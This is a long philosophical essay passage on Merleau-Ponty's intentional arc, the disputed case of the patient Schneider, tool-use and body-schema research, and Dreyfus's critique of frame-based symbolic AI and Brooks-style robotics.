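Motor intentionality concerns particular movements. The intentional arc places these movements, and everything else a person perceives or thinks, within a single situation. Merleau-Ponty introduces the term by writing that the arc "projects around us our past, our future, our human milieu", along with our physical, ideological and moral situation. It unites the senses with one another, with intelligence and with movement, and in Schneider's illness it "goes limp". Heinbokel (2021) notes in *From Johann to Maurice* that the expression came from the 1920s psychiatric literature on schizophrenia. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later interpreted the arc as a loop through which acquired skills change how things look.

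Goldstein's house is probably the best illustration. Suppose one of his friends passes it on the way to buy bread. She sees it as his house although she isn't going there. Without stopping to think, she may remember last week's dinner, notice that the lights are on, and feel that it is too late to ring the bell. Her past visits and the visit she might make now are part of how the house looks to her, while to Schneider on the same errand it is just another building.

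Merleau-Ponty considers comparing the arc to a searchlight that can point in any direction, but decides the image is misleading. It assumes the objects are already there for the light to fall on, and he had made the same complaint about the empiricist theory of attention. The arc is supposed to explain how there come to be objects for us at all, with some already standing out as relevant.

The weakest step is the inference from Schneider's many difficulties to one underlying function. A splinter can damage several functions at once, and a man who has to trace every outline by moving his head may avoid walks because they tire him. Merleau-Ponty doesn't deny that the injury did its damage mainly through vision, but he thinks it also affected something deeper. His evidence is how well the symptoms fit together, so his argument depends heavily on whether Gelb and Goldstein described them correctly.

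### Whether the reports can be trusted

The neurologists Jung and Bay examined Schneider separately in the 1940s, and neither could confirm the original findings. Bay and his colleagues thought his behavior affected and rehearsed. In one test, they told him they were showing him a picture for longer each time, and he reported seeing it better and better, although the time never changed. They also cited a short, visually detailed essay he had written in 1916 about a walk through a botanical garden in Frankfurt. Bay decided that Schneider had never had agnosia and had learned his symptoms from years of examinations. Jung was more polite but reached a similar conclusion. He found that Schneider recognized many of the original test pictures immediately, and that his head movements had no visible connection with what he was looking at and stopped when something new caught his interest.

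More recently, the neurologist Georg Goldenberg has argued that Gelb and Goldstein were so eager for a comprehensive theory of the mind that they embellished the case, and that Schneider learned to be the patient they wanted. One of his better points, which Marotta and Behrmann report in *Patient Schn* (2004), is that Schneider claimed to have no visual imagery but could draw unusually well from memory.

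Defenders of the case have several replies. The neuropsychologist Martha Farah suggests that Schneider may have recovered by the 1940s, as at least one similar patient did. She and Marotta and Behrmann also point out that later patients with comparable problems began tracing outlines spontaneously, so Schneider is unlikely to have invented the habit to please his doctors. Jensen found that Gelb and Goldstein had themselves noticed and explained a supposed contradiction in their account of how Schneider read. Frisch adds that Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who had shown that the horse Clever Hans was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners rather than doing arithmetic, also helped test Schneider's sight. That experience should have made Pfungst hard to fool in this way. By the time of the later examinations, bombing had destroyed Schneider's shop and he may have feared for his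 pension, which could explain why he seemed rehearsed.

These replies don't all fit together. Goldstein saw Schneider again in 1954 and wrote that his behavior was completely unchanged, though he published no results from this examination. If he was right, recovery cannot explain what Jung and Bay found. Schneider also ran a grocery shop for twelve years, and after the war his village elected him mayor. Yet Merleau-Ponty describes him as wanting to have political opinions but knowing that it is useless to try. Either Schneider improved a great deal or the early reports exaggerated, and Goldstein's claim that he was unchanged counts against improvement.

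Marotta and Behrmann find the visual part of the case believable but would change the diagnosis. Gelb and Goldstein held that Schneider had apperceptive agnosia, in which a person cannot form a coherent visual impression of an object and usually cannot copy or match even simple shapes. Marotta and Behrmann propose integrative agnosia, in which a person sees the parts of an object but cannot combine them into a whole. One patient with this condition could easily find a slanted line among upright ones but had trouble finding an upright T among tilted Ts, which requires putting two strokes together. Some patients recognize a silhouette better than a detailed drawing, because the extra lines give them more pieces to assemble. The diagnosis fits Schneider's piecemeal way of identifying things, although Marotta and Behrmann concede that Gelb and Goldstein's evidence was not conclusive.

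Their review covers only Schneider's vision. It makes the story of the fountain pen more credible, but it doesn't show whether he could reach for a bite he couldn't point to, and the argument for motor intentionality depends mostly on that. Goldstein reported the same split between grasping and pointing in other patients, so the argument doesn't rest on Schneider alone, though it does rely heavily on Goldstein.

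### Whether Schneider had motor intentionality or lacked it

Even if every report is accurate, Merleau-Ponty's use of them has a problem, which the philosopher Richard Zaner noticed in 1964 and Jensen has analyzed in detail. Merleau-Ponty first presents Schneider's reaching and wallet-making as examples of the body directing itself at things without representing where they are. A few pages later, he introduces motor intentionality as what Schneider lacks when he tries to draw a circle. If Merleau-Ponty means the same ability in both places, he contradicts himself. If he means only that the ability is present when Schneider succeeds and absent when Schneider fails, it doesn't explain why Schneider succeeds or fails.

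A misattributed quotation compounds the problem. Merleau-Ponty quotes Schneider as saying that his movements seem to follow from the situation and that he is scarcely aware of any voluntary initiative. Jensen checked the source and found that the words are Goldstein's description of how a healthy person experiences everyday routines. So when Merleau-Ponty applies the description to healthy people, he isn't learning anything about them from Schneider.

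Jensen's solution is to put more weight on what Schneider had lost. Motor intentionality comes in degrees, and Schneider had a reduced form of it in which the range of possible actions had shrunk to the task in front of him. His wallet-making therefore differs from a healthy craftsman's even where the two look the same. This account agrees with what Merleau-Ponty says about Schneider's sense of touch, and with his general warning that we cannot work out what is normal by reversing what we find in illness. It counts against the philosopher Sean Kelly's view that Schneider had a pure form of the ability that healthy people use in skilled action.

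Jackson (2017), in *Maurice Merleau-Ponty's concept of motor intentionality*, goes further and argues that all of Schneider's movements were pathological. In healthy action, she says, a situation draws movements out of the body (solicitation), and the body also sets up a situation around itself (projection). Motor intentionality is the two working as one, and in Schneider they no longer worked together. Needle and leather could solicit his hands, but he couldn't adapt if something interrupted him. He could project a situation only with the help of tricks, such as swinging his arm until it arrived at a salute. Healthy people use tricks too, like a tennis player who keeps her eyes on the sky after serving so she doesn't drop her head. But she can give up the trick once she has learned the stroke, whereas Schneider always needed his.

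The comparison with learners is illuminating, but Jackson's claim that Schneider's habitual movements felt involuntary to him relies on the misattributed quotation. Jackson replies to Jensen that Schneider may well have described himself in the same terms, since he had probably picked up Goldstein's language over years of working with him. That is uncomfortably close to Bay's accusation. Jensen's reading is safer because it requires less evidence.

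### What survives, and what follows for machines

If Goldenberg is right and the reports are worthless, Schneider's case does not prove that an injury can separate grasping from pointing, or that a single function underlies perception, movement and thought. Merleau-Ponty would still have his descriptions of healthy action, such as beckoning to a friend, and the distinction between responding to what is there and reckoning with what might be. Anyone can recognize that distinction without having met a patient, and Schneider would serve only as an illustration of it.

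Even on the most favorable view of the evidence, Schneider's case supports the claim that meaning depends on the body only in the sense that it connects meaning with the ability to act. His arms and legs were uninjured, but brain damage had changed his ability to act with them. The case doesn't show that only flesh and blood can provide that ability.

Responding quickly and appropriately to actual tasks is not enough to show that a person or a machine is open to possible ones, as Schneider's case illustrates. A robot arm in a warehouse may pick up parcels quickly however they are lying, and adjust its grip when one slips. Schneider's work at his bench was at least as flexible, yet he had trouble with anything the job did not require. Razavi rightly says that a trade such as his mixes concrete and abstract movements, so the line between them isn't sharp, but the point about actual and possible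 tasks still holds.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further, endorsing Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop's argument that roboticists confuse complex behavior with intrinsic significance, that is, significance for the robot itself. Schneider's case can't support that conclusion. His range of possibilities was narrow, but the mosquito bite bothered him and he cared about doing his work properly. In terms of the five questions, he clearly acted from a body and had something at stake, and his old habits still shaped what he noticed at his bench. He fell short mainly in going beyond the given situation. A robot that fell short in the same way might resemble him in the other respects, or in none of them.

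Giving the robot arm Schneider's test would not help, because it can trace a perfect circle in the air on command by calculating a series of positions and moving through them. Merleau-Ponty thought that healthy people don't move this way. Gelb and Goldstein, as a rule, asked how a patient had reached the right answer as well as whether he had, since he might have found a workaround. They then blocked the workaround by holding Schneider's head still or showing him a picture too briefly for him to trace. One could similarly interrupt the robot halfway through a lift, or ask it to show a new colleague the movement without a parcel. A human packer giving that demonstration would bend her knees more than necessary and slow down at the part that people get wrong.

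## The blind man's cane and the organist: how the body learns meaning

The packer who shows a colleague how to lift probably couldn't say how far she bends her knees. She learned by lifting, and it is now a habit. Merleau-Ponty thought that habits raise the same difficulties for empiricists and intellectualists as Schneider's movements do, and anyone can examine their own habits. They also show how a thing can gain a meaning it didn't have before, as organ stops do when someone who saw them only as knobs learns to play.

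### The body schema

Neurologists introduced the term "body schema" in the early twentieth century for the constantly updated sense of posture that people have without looking at themselves. One of them, Henry Head, compared it to a taximeter, which shows the distance already converted into shillings and pence. Similarly, we feel each new position of an arm in relation to the last one, without adding up the movements that led to it.

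Merleau-Ponty adopted the term "body schema" but tied it to what a person is doing. If I lean on a desk with both hands, I feel my hands distinctly, and the rest of my body trails behind them "like a comet's tail". If I want to pick up the telephone, I can stretch my arm, lean forward or half stand up, and I know without comparing measurements that all three will work. He calls the body schema a "system of equivalences" because it lets a person transfer a task from one set of movements to another without calculating the conversion.

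Some brain-injured patients could no longer copy the gestures of a person facing them. When their doctor raised one hand to his ear and the other to his nose, they might touch both ears, even though they knew very well what they had to do. They could copy him when they stood next to him and watched him in a mirror.

The schema also covers actions that a person hasn't yet performed. The Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer had people look at a room only through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. At first a man crossing the room seemed to lean, and a piece of cardboard seemed to fall diagonally. After a few minutes the scene suddenly looked upright, although the viewers had not moved around in it. Merleau-Ponty writes that "my body is wherever it has something to do," and he explains the change by what one could do in the reflected room, such as walk across it or open a cupboard.

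### The cane, the typewriter and the organ

Merleau-Ponty introduces the blind man's cane with two other examples. A woman with a long feather in her hat keeps it clear of doorways without calculating, and an experienced driver sees that the car will fit through a gap. Someone who picks up a cane for the first time feels it pressing on their palm and has to guess what it has hit. A practiced user feels the curb at the tip. The cane has changed from an object he perceives into "an instrument with which he perceives". He knows where the curb is without working it out from the cane's length. If anything, he knows the length from what he can reach with it.

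Merleau-Ponty holds that habit relieves the blind man of the task of interpreting the pressures of the cane on his hand. One could object that he still interprets them, only very quickly. Merleau-Ponty's account convincingly describes what a practiced user notices, but it leaves open whether the user's nervous system has taken over the task.

Typing is a better argument against treating habit as applied knowledge. People can type well without being able to say where the letters are on the keyboard, so they are not consulting a layout they could describe. Merleau-Ponty calls this "a knowledge in our hands". Many people know their front door code this way, and can tell a guest the number only after pretending to press the keys.

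A person who learns a skill acquires a way of dealing with a certain kind of situation, and can often use it with different movements or a different limb. Someone who has only ever signed their name with a pen can write it in wet sand with a foot. If habits were chains of reflexes, in which the sight of each letter triggers a finger movement, the skill would not carry over to the foot.

Intellectualists reply that a person learning a dance might first analyze the steps into a formula and then build the dance from movements they already know, such as walking. Merleau-Ponty answers that the formula is no use until the body has "caught" the movement. Someone who has memorized the steps of a waltz from a diagram may still struggle to dance it with a partner.

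Merleau-Ponty thought the organist showed most clearly what was wrong with explaining habit as either conditioned reflex or conscious planning. An experienced organist can be ready to perform after an hour on an unfamiliar instrument that has more or fewer keyboards and stops in different places. An hour is too short to replace one set of conditioned reflexes with another. In his account, the organist doesn't behave like someone drawing up a plan either. He tries the pedals, pulls out the stops and settles into the organ "as one settles into a house". Each stop matters to him as the source of a certain musical or emotional effect, and its position is simply where he can get that effect.

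Merleau-Ponty introduces the organist example with "it is said", and it is weaker than he thinks. Organists do read the labels on stops, and many pencil their choices into the score. An hour of practice is too short to learn each connection from scratch, but a player who already knew how organs are generally laid out would need to adjust only a few details, and an hour might be plenty.

### How a body can understand

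Merleau-Ponty says that the body "understands" a movement. By "understanding" he means experiencing the agreement between "what we aim at and what is given". He admits that this sounds absurd, and it would be if understanding always meant bringing a sensation under a concept and the body were just a physical object. When I put my hand on my knee, I feel at every moment that the movement is going as I meant it to. Someone learning to type lacks this feeling at first, then has it for short words, and eventually for whole sentences. By then they notice their fingers only when one slips.

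This definition rightly allows understanding to come in degrees and to go wrong. It also depends heavily on the word "experience". Cruise control compares the speed the driver has set with the car's actual speed and corrects the difference. If agreement between aim and result were enough, cruise control would understand driving at 60 miles an hour. Merleau-Ponty would deny this, because nothing in the mechanism experiences the agreement, but his definition doesn't explain what such an experience requires.

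### The best distance from a picture

Merleau-Ponty finds the same kind of fit in ordinary looking. For any object, as for a painting in a gallery, "there is an optimal distance from which it asks to be seen". Visitors see brushstrokes if they stand too close and lose the detail if they stand too far away. They move until the picture comes together, usually without deciding to. He describes lived distance as a tension around a norm rather than a number of meters. Skin under a magnifying glass looks like the surface of the moon, and a person seen from very far away looks like a puppet, but somewhere in between we see a living body.

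Later writers, including Dreyfus, call this tendency "maximal grip", while Merleau-Ponty usually speaks of the body's "hold" on things. The tendency applies to angle as well as distance. If I stand behind the head of someone's bed and keep looking at their upside-down face, it eventually stops looking like a face and becomes monstrous, with a red, toothed opening in the forehead. To see a face, he says, one's eyes must be able to follow a certain route over it, and the route doesn't work backward. Here, as elsewhere, he relies on *sens* meaning both "direction" and "sense", because a face turned in the wrong direction loses its sense.

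The best position for viewing a picture depends on the viewer's task as well as the picture. A restorer looking for cracks will stand much closer than a visitor, and both will be in the right place. This fits Merleau-Ponty's view that our tasks organize our bodies, but it makes his phrase about what an object "asks" somewhat misleading.

### Whether tools change the felt length of an arm

If people take tools into the body schema, using a tool should change how they move afterward. In the best-known test, described in the review *Tool-use* (Martel, Cardinali and colleagues, 2016), people used a mechanical grabber for ten minutes. When they then reached for things with a bare hand, their arm took longer to get to its top speed, and that speed was lower, as it is in people with naturally long arms. The way they opened their fingers didn't change. *The Embodiment of Objects* (2019), another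 review, adds that the grabber was 40 centimeters long. After using the grabber, blindfolded participants who pointed to where an experimenter had touched them put their elbow and middle fingertip farther apart than before.

A later experiment came closer to the blind man's situation. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2019), in *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action*, had blindfolded people use a tool they had never seen, and found the same change in reaching. The participants moved as if their arm were longer, but their estimates of their forearm's length did not change, much as a typist can find a letter without being able to say where it is.

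Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel (2026), in *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, studied people using an actual cane. They blindfolded 27 younger and 16 older adults who had never used a cane and gave them a 120-centimeter one. Participants searched a table for a small wooden block in one task and walked around an empty room, sweeping the floor ahead, in the other. They then rated statements on a scale from −50 to +50, with +17 as the threshold for clear agreement.

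Younger participants strongly agreed that they controlled the cane, with average ratings of about 33 after searching and 35 after walking. They did not clearly agree that it was an extension of their hand or part of their body (−8 and +8). Older participants also felt in control (24 and 19), and their sense that the cane belonged to their body rose from about zero after searching to just under the threshold after walking.

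These results count less against Merleau-Ponty than they might seem. He did call the cane an "appendage of the body", but his main claim was that a practiced user stops noticing the cane and notices the curb. One questionnaire statement came close to this, saying that the hand "no longer mattered" and one needed only to sense the cane. The researchers averaged it with two others, including one about seeming to have more than one right hand, and the average was near zero. The participants were also sighted and had at most 20 minutes' practice at each task, so they were closer to the beginner who feels the cane in their palm.

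Other measurements are harder to interpret. Researchers often press two points on the forearm and ask how far apart they feel, on the theory that the answer will change if the arm's felt length changes. Sun and Tang (2019), in *Tool-Use Training Induces Changes of the Body Schema in the Limb*, found that the points felt farther apart after blindfolded people searched with a cane. After people walked with one, distances also felt longer on the calf, which had not held the cane.

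In *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance*, Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser (2026) found the opposite. They trained 32 adults to move cubes with a grabber in virtual reality. After 120 attempts, participants judged the points to be on average 5.7 millimeters closer together than before. Sessions of 30, 60 or 90 attempts had no reliable effect. Participants also did not think they could reach farther. They had underestimated their reach before training, and did so by another one to two and a half centimeters afterward.

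Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser acknowledge that psychologists disagree about what the touch test measures. If two points on the arm feel closer together, the brain may be treating the arm as longer, so that the same gap takes up a smaller share of it, or as shorter. Until someone settles this, the test is not much use, because either an increase or a decrease in the felt distance could count as evidence of a longer arm.

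Some researchers doubt that there is a general effect. Bell and Macuga (2022), in *Knowing Your Boundaries*, found no change in how people represented their bodies after a more varied task of gathering and sorting objects with a tool. They note some evidence that the effects don't extend beyond very simple tasks. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) criticizes a famous study in which neurons in a monkey's brain began to respond to food farther away after the monkey had used a tool. Their response doesn't show that the brain treats the tool like a hand. A more direct test compares the brain's responses to hands and to tools. The paper cites such a comparison in 32 people with artificial limbs as evidence that using a tool does not make it more like a body part.

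*Body Schema plasticity of the arm* (Zigrino, Zivi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies whose definitions and tasks differ so much that their results are difficult to compare. The changes in reaching best support Merleau-Ponty, because he thought the body schema was for movement.

### Seeing with the skin

Sensory substitution devices, which feed information from one sense through another, go further than the cane. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita seated blind volunteers in a converted dental chair with 400 Teflon tips in its back. A camera on a tripod controlled the tips, which pressed a rough image onto the volunteer's skin. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023), the volunteers learned over days to tell vertical from diagonal lines, and the more advanced could distinguish simple objects and even faces. They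 did better when they could point the camera themselves.

*The co-constitution of the self and the world* (2014) emphasizes this last result. People who actively use the device come to perceive an object at a distance, with a position and a shape, although all the stimulation is on their skin. The paper concludes that this form of perception comes from action. It closely resembles perception with the cane, since in both cases the person stops attending to the pressure and attends to the object.

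But the volunteers had learned to recognize some things with a camera that other people controlled. Moving the camera also gives the user more views of an object, so it may help by supplying more information. Separating the two explanations would require giving a second person the same sequence of pressures without letting them steer the camera. Even if that person did worse, the result wouldn't show that perception always requires movement, because Wertheimer's viewers saw the room turn upright while they stayed where they were.

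Bach-y-Rita himself drew a different lesson. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* (2021) reports his view that we see through the brain's interpretation of electrical signals, with help from memory and context, so signals from the skin can replace signals from the eye. This view conflicts with that of Merleau-Ponty, who had denied that the blind man interprets anything.

### Habit or an internal model

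Many neuroscientists would explain all these cases by internal models, mechanisms in the brain that predict how the body will move and what it will feel as a result. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* (2020) summarizes evidence that people can acquire new internal models when they learn to use tools. Applied to the cane, the explanation is roughly that the brain learns how a swing normally feels in the hand. When the cane hits a curb, the pressure differs from the prediction, and the brain uses the angle of the arm and the learned length of the cane to work out where the obstacle is. The blind man becomes aware only of the result. This accounts for everything he experiences, including why he no longer notices the cane.

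The after-effects also favor the idea of some kind of stored change over some psychologists' view that a tool becomes part of the body only through the ongoing coupling of movement and sensation. People kept reaching as if they had longer arms after they had put the grabber down, when that coupling had ended.

Merleau-Ponty could accept that practice has lasting effects, since otherwise there would be no habits. He denied, as with Schneider, that movement relies on a representation the person could also use for pointing, and a prediction in the nervous system that the person can't access isn't one. The blindfolded participants illustrate the difference, because their reaching changed while their estimates did not. Zigrino and colleagues also report, in his favor, that people's stored sense of the size and shape of their own hands is systematically distorted, and that nobody has convincingly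 explained how they could make precise movements if they relied on it. An internal-model theorist can answer that the brain uses another, more accurate model for movement.

The experiments support Merleau-Ponty's description of skill, but they don't rule out a stored model as its cause. Engineers can build such models, and some robots learn models of their own bodies. If having a cane "in hand" consists only of having such a model, a robot could have one "in hand" too.

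But the organist's case involves more than reach. A machine could use a model of the instrument to locate every stop, but not to learn that the flute suits the slow movement and the trumpet would ruin it. The organist learns this by playing a few bars and listening. A programmer could give the machine a list of which stops suit which passages, but that list would depend on someone else's listening.

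## Programs with stored frames and robots without maps: the problem of relevance

From the 1960s to the 1980s, many AI researchers hoped to write down enough common sense for a computer to deal with everyday life. A list of which organ stops suit which passages would be a small piece of it. The researchers' most persistent critic was the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), who co-translated Merleau-Ponty's essay collection *Sense and Non-Sense*. He drew on Merleau-Ponty and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that the project would fail.

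### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

While Dreyfus was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students from its AI laboratory told him that philosophers had spent two thousand years failing to understand intelligence, and that the laboratory was now succeeding. The RAND Corporation, a research organization where his brother worked, then hired him to assess the programs of two AI pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), he concluded that the programs could solve certain kinds of problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself. RAND released his report in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections. That same year, Simon predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do anything a person could do. Dreyfus published his book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972.

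The programs Dreyfus criticized are now called symbolic AI. They store facts as strings of symbols and manipulate them by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. Such a program can process the word "dog" correctly without ever having encountered a dog. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls being surprised by how much of this came from philosophy, including Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculating and Kant's that concepts are rules. He thought AI researchers had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research program, and that they would repeat its failure.

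### A birthday party and a restaurant

Marvin Minsky, who headed the MIT laboratory, knew that common sense could not be a collection of separate facts. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) proposed storing it in larger units called frames. A frame is a data structure for a typical situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots for the details, most of them already filled with defaults that the program uses until it has information to the contrary.

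Minsky illustrates this with a story that his student Eugene Charniak had studied. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Any reader understands that Jane wants to buy a present and has no money, although the words "present" and "money" do not appear in the story.

In Minsky's scheme, the mention of a birthday party calls up the party frame. By default, its slots have guests wearing their Sunday best, playing hide and seek, and eating cake and ice cream. The slot for the present has no default but contains questions that guests usually face, such as whether the host will like the present and where to get the money. Jane's thought about the kite matches the first question. A separate frame for piggy banks connects shaking the bank with getting money out, and so with the second question.

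A friend then tells Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Grammatically, "it" could refer to Jack's old kite. But the program is already filling in a frame for buying a present, which has a slot for returning the purchase to the shop, and only the new kite fits that slot. If the frame works as intended, the program never tests the old kite as a possible meaning of "it".

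In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, the computer scientist Roger Schank called his version of frames "scripts". His restaurant script has roles for a customer, waitress, chef and cashier, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Given a story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless, a program with this script can add that he sat down. If John then asks the waitress to yell at the chef, the program needs another script for complaining. Schank realized that people also understand events for which they have no script. For example, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to get some arsenic. Schank thought a program could make sense of this with a general plan for gaining power, which would work equally well for a story about a would-be king.

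### How the program finds the right frame

Both schemes depend on calling up the right structure at the right time. Schank gave each script "headers", which are words and circumstances that activate it. The word "restaurant" activates the restaurant script only in the context of getting fed. Otherwise, the program would predict a menu from the sentence "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant." So the program has to determine that a sentence is about a meal before it can use what it has stored about meals. Suppose the next sentence is "The driver looked at the menu while the tank filled." A reader would guess that he might stay for lunch, but the program needs another rule for when a delivery can turn into a meal.

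Dreyfus argued that such difficulties would never end. A system of frames is not in any situation, so it needs a frame for recognizing which situation it faces. It then needs a way to recognize when that frame applies, and so on. Brey explains the same regress with the word "hot", which can mean either "at a high temperature" or "spicy". A programmer might add a rule that "hot" means "spicy" when the text is about peppery food. But a text about Mexican cooking may also mention a hot plate, so the rule needs an exception, which will need further exceptions of its own.

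Minsky himself raised the question of how a program finds the right frame, and he partly answered it. The program guesses a frame and tries to fill its slots. If the guess fails, the program uses the mismatch to choose what to try next. For example, something that matches the chair frame but is much too small may be a toy. Minsky also allowed for a basic associative memory that would bring up likely frames without consulting other frames.

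This reply stops the regress as a matter of logic, because the search for frames can end in a mechanism that isn't a frame. But Minsky expected basic association to succeed alone only in fairly simple situations. In others, the program would need knowledge about how its own knowledge was organized, and someone would have to supply that knowledge or explain how the program could learn it. The regress shows that recognizing a situation can't consist entirely in consulting stored descriptions of situations. Dreyfus thought that in people a skilled body supplies what the descriptions can't. The regress doesn't establish this, because it leaves open what kind of mechanism is needed.

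According to Dreyfus, Minsky was convinced that a few million facts would be enough for common sense. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tested a similar idea with CYC, a project begun in 1984 to codify over a million assertions, such as "People normally wear underwear." Brey reports that by 2001 companies could buy CYC for tasks such as searching databases, but no one still expected it to solve machine translation. This result is evidence against the idea that common sense consists mainly of having enough facts.

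### The frame problem and the bettor

The frame problem is how a program can determine, when something changes, which of its stored facts still hold and which it must update. Suppose a program keeps a description of a classroom, and someone writes "open windows" on the blackboard. The program has to update its description of the board but not of the windows, and it has to leave the desks, the lights and the date as they were without checking them all. The name comes from a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and is unrelated to Minsky's frames.

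Dreyfus considered the frame problem one version of a wider problem of relevance, which is how a system picks out what matters now from everything it could consider. In his best-known example, someone betting on a horse race can usually look only at the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and in some races such a fact is decisive. Experienced bettors can see that such facts matter when they come across them. A programmer could add goldenrod allergies to a program's list of relevant facts, but no list would be complete, because almost anything could turn out to matter.

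In everyday problems, even the goal can change. Brey imagines someone who has locked their keys in the car outside a supermarket. They might try to get the keys out, unless a friend can bring a spare set. If they are in a hurry, they may just want to get home. They see a wire hanger in the street as litter until they think of using it to open the door.

Minsky agreed that relevance was a "key issue", and he explained well why formal logic couldn't deal with it. In ordinary logic, adding an axiom can add conclusions but never remove any. If a programmer adds axioms about what is irrelevant, the program will still derive every useless conclusion, along with statements that they are useless. Minsky asked whether a program that has read in a physics book that strong fields bend light should worry, when it crosses a road, that a mad scientist has built an invisible car. He hoped frames would do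 better by bringing up only what usually matters.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who believed that much of the mind works like a computer, was as pessimistic as Dreyfus about relevance. As Dreyfus quotes him, Fodor wrote in 1983 that nobody had a computational method for bringing a whole system of beliefs to bear on a single case.

People seem to avoid the problem most of the time, and Dreyfus thought that Merleau-Ponty had explained how. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners but notices the marks on the board, and if the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows without searching her beliefs about them. Her experience of classrooms has changed how this one looks to her, which is how Dreyfus understood the intentional arc.

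This describes the teacher well but doesn't explain the bettor. Goldenrod may never have mattered in any race the bettor has seen, in which case past races can't have made it stand out. Dreyfus had once found the ability to see what is relevant almost magical. In 2007 he wrote that it no longer seemed a mystery, since learning changes the brain so that people experience relevance directly. That restates the ability more than it explains how it works. The example also overstates how good people are at this. Many bettors would hear about the allergy and not see its relevance, so a machine would not need to be infallible to match them.

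### Robots that consult the world

Like programs that read stories, early robots had to deal with relevance. The best known was Shakey, which researchers in California built in the late 1960s. It had a television camera, and a separate computer turned the pictures into a symbolic description of the room. A planning program used the description to work out a series of actions, such as going around a block or pushing it somewhere else.

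Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence without Reason*, points out that Shakey's builders made this possible by preparing the rooms it worked in. They left the rooms bare except for a few large blocks and wedges, whose faces they had painted in different colors so that the camera could find the edges. Dark baseboards marked where the pale floor met the walls. The builders had removed nearly everything irrelevant. Twenty years later, Brooks writes, no robot had matched Shakey's full performance while working in an ordinary office.

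Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought building a complete internal model of the surroundings was unrealistic and unnecessary. His robots kept checking their sensors instead. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes one called Allen, which had three layers of control. The first kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. A higher layer took effect only when the layer below it was not busy.

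Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor when someone steps in front of it. The sensor readings change, the first layer takes over, and Allen turns aside. Once the way is clear, the third layer takes effect again. Allen never identifies the obstacle as a person or marks it on a map, so when the person leaves, it has no stored fact to correct. Brooks said his robots could handle the frame problem because they used the world as its own model.

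The approach also worked outdoors. In the 1980s the US Defense Department paid for a vehicle designed to follow paved roads using a camera. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead, and according to Brooks the results were often "ludicrously wrong". Two teams then simplified the task to finding which part of the camera image was road and steering to stay on it, and their vehicles drove successfully.

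Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that the meaningful objects around us are "the world itself", rather than a model of it in the mind. Brooks later said Dreyfus was right about how closely people's dealings with the world depend on having a body, but denied being influenced by Heidegger. He added in a footnote that agreeing with some of Dreyfus's views did not mean accepting all of Dreyfus's arguments.

### Pengi and "the bee I am chasing"

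Two other MIT researchers, Philip Agre and David Chapman, applied similar ideas to the video game Pengo, in which the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes and kills hostile bees by kicking cubes at them. *Pengi* describes a program that played the game without making plans or building an explicit model of it.

A conventional program would give each bee a permanent label, such as BEE-34, and track its position. Pengi instead represented things by their role in what it was doing. One of its categories was "the bee I am chasing", which could apply to different bees at different moments. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the speaker's situation.

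Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, use an example to explain how Pengi worked. No cube is lined up with the bee, but if the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, it will slide until it hits a second cube and stop directly in line with the bee. The penguin can then go around and kick it again. A planning program would work out four steps in advance, then keep checking that no other bee had spoiled the arrangement. Pengi might make the same four moves, but it would choose each one from what was on the screen at that moment. It would make the last kick because a cube beside the penguin was now in line with a bee, without any record that this move was the fourth in a sequence.

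This made Pengi flexible. It dropped one course of action when something went wrong and took up another when an opportunity arose, sometimes combining them in useful ways that Agre and Chapman had not foreseen. They admitted that it also "regularly does silly things" in situations they had not yet wired it to handle.

Agre and Chapman made modest claims for Pengi, and they used an everyday example to explain what people can do beyond it. Agre wrote directions from his apartment in Boston to the subway: go left out the door, go down to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who didn't know the area found the station easily, though the directions didn't mention a detour around a fence or that Essex Street had no sign at that corner. Agre also relied on people not to mistake a driveway for the first right, and to avoid the street if it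 was full of slush or looked dangerous.

### Why Dreyfus thought the robots avoided the problem

Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance, but he thought that Brooks had sidestepped the problem of relevance instead of solving it. Brooks's robot Allen responded to a small set of features its sensors could detect, and its builders had chosen both the features and the responses. It treated a chair, a person and a fire all as obstacles, and it couldn't discover that one of them mattered in a new way.

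Dreyfus thought the same of Pengi, though he admired it more and admitted that Agre had in one respect understood Heidegger better than he had. Heidegger thought that someone absorbed in work deals directly with something "for hammering", rather than first noticing a hammer and then assigning it a use. Dreyfus had taken this as a claim about a special class of objects, equipment, while Agre saw that it was about roles. But the roles in Pengi were fixed. When a cube was in the right place, a rule made the program kick it, and playing more would never change which cubes stood out.

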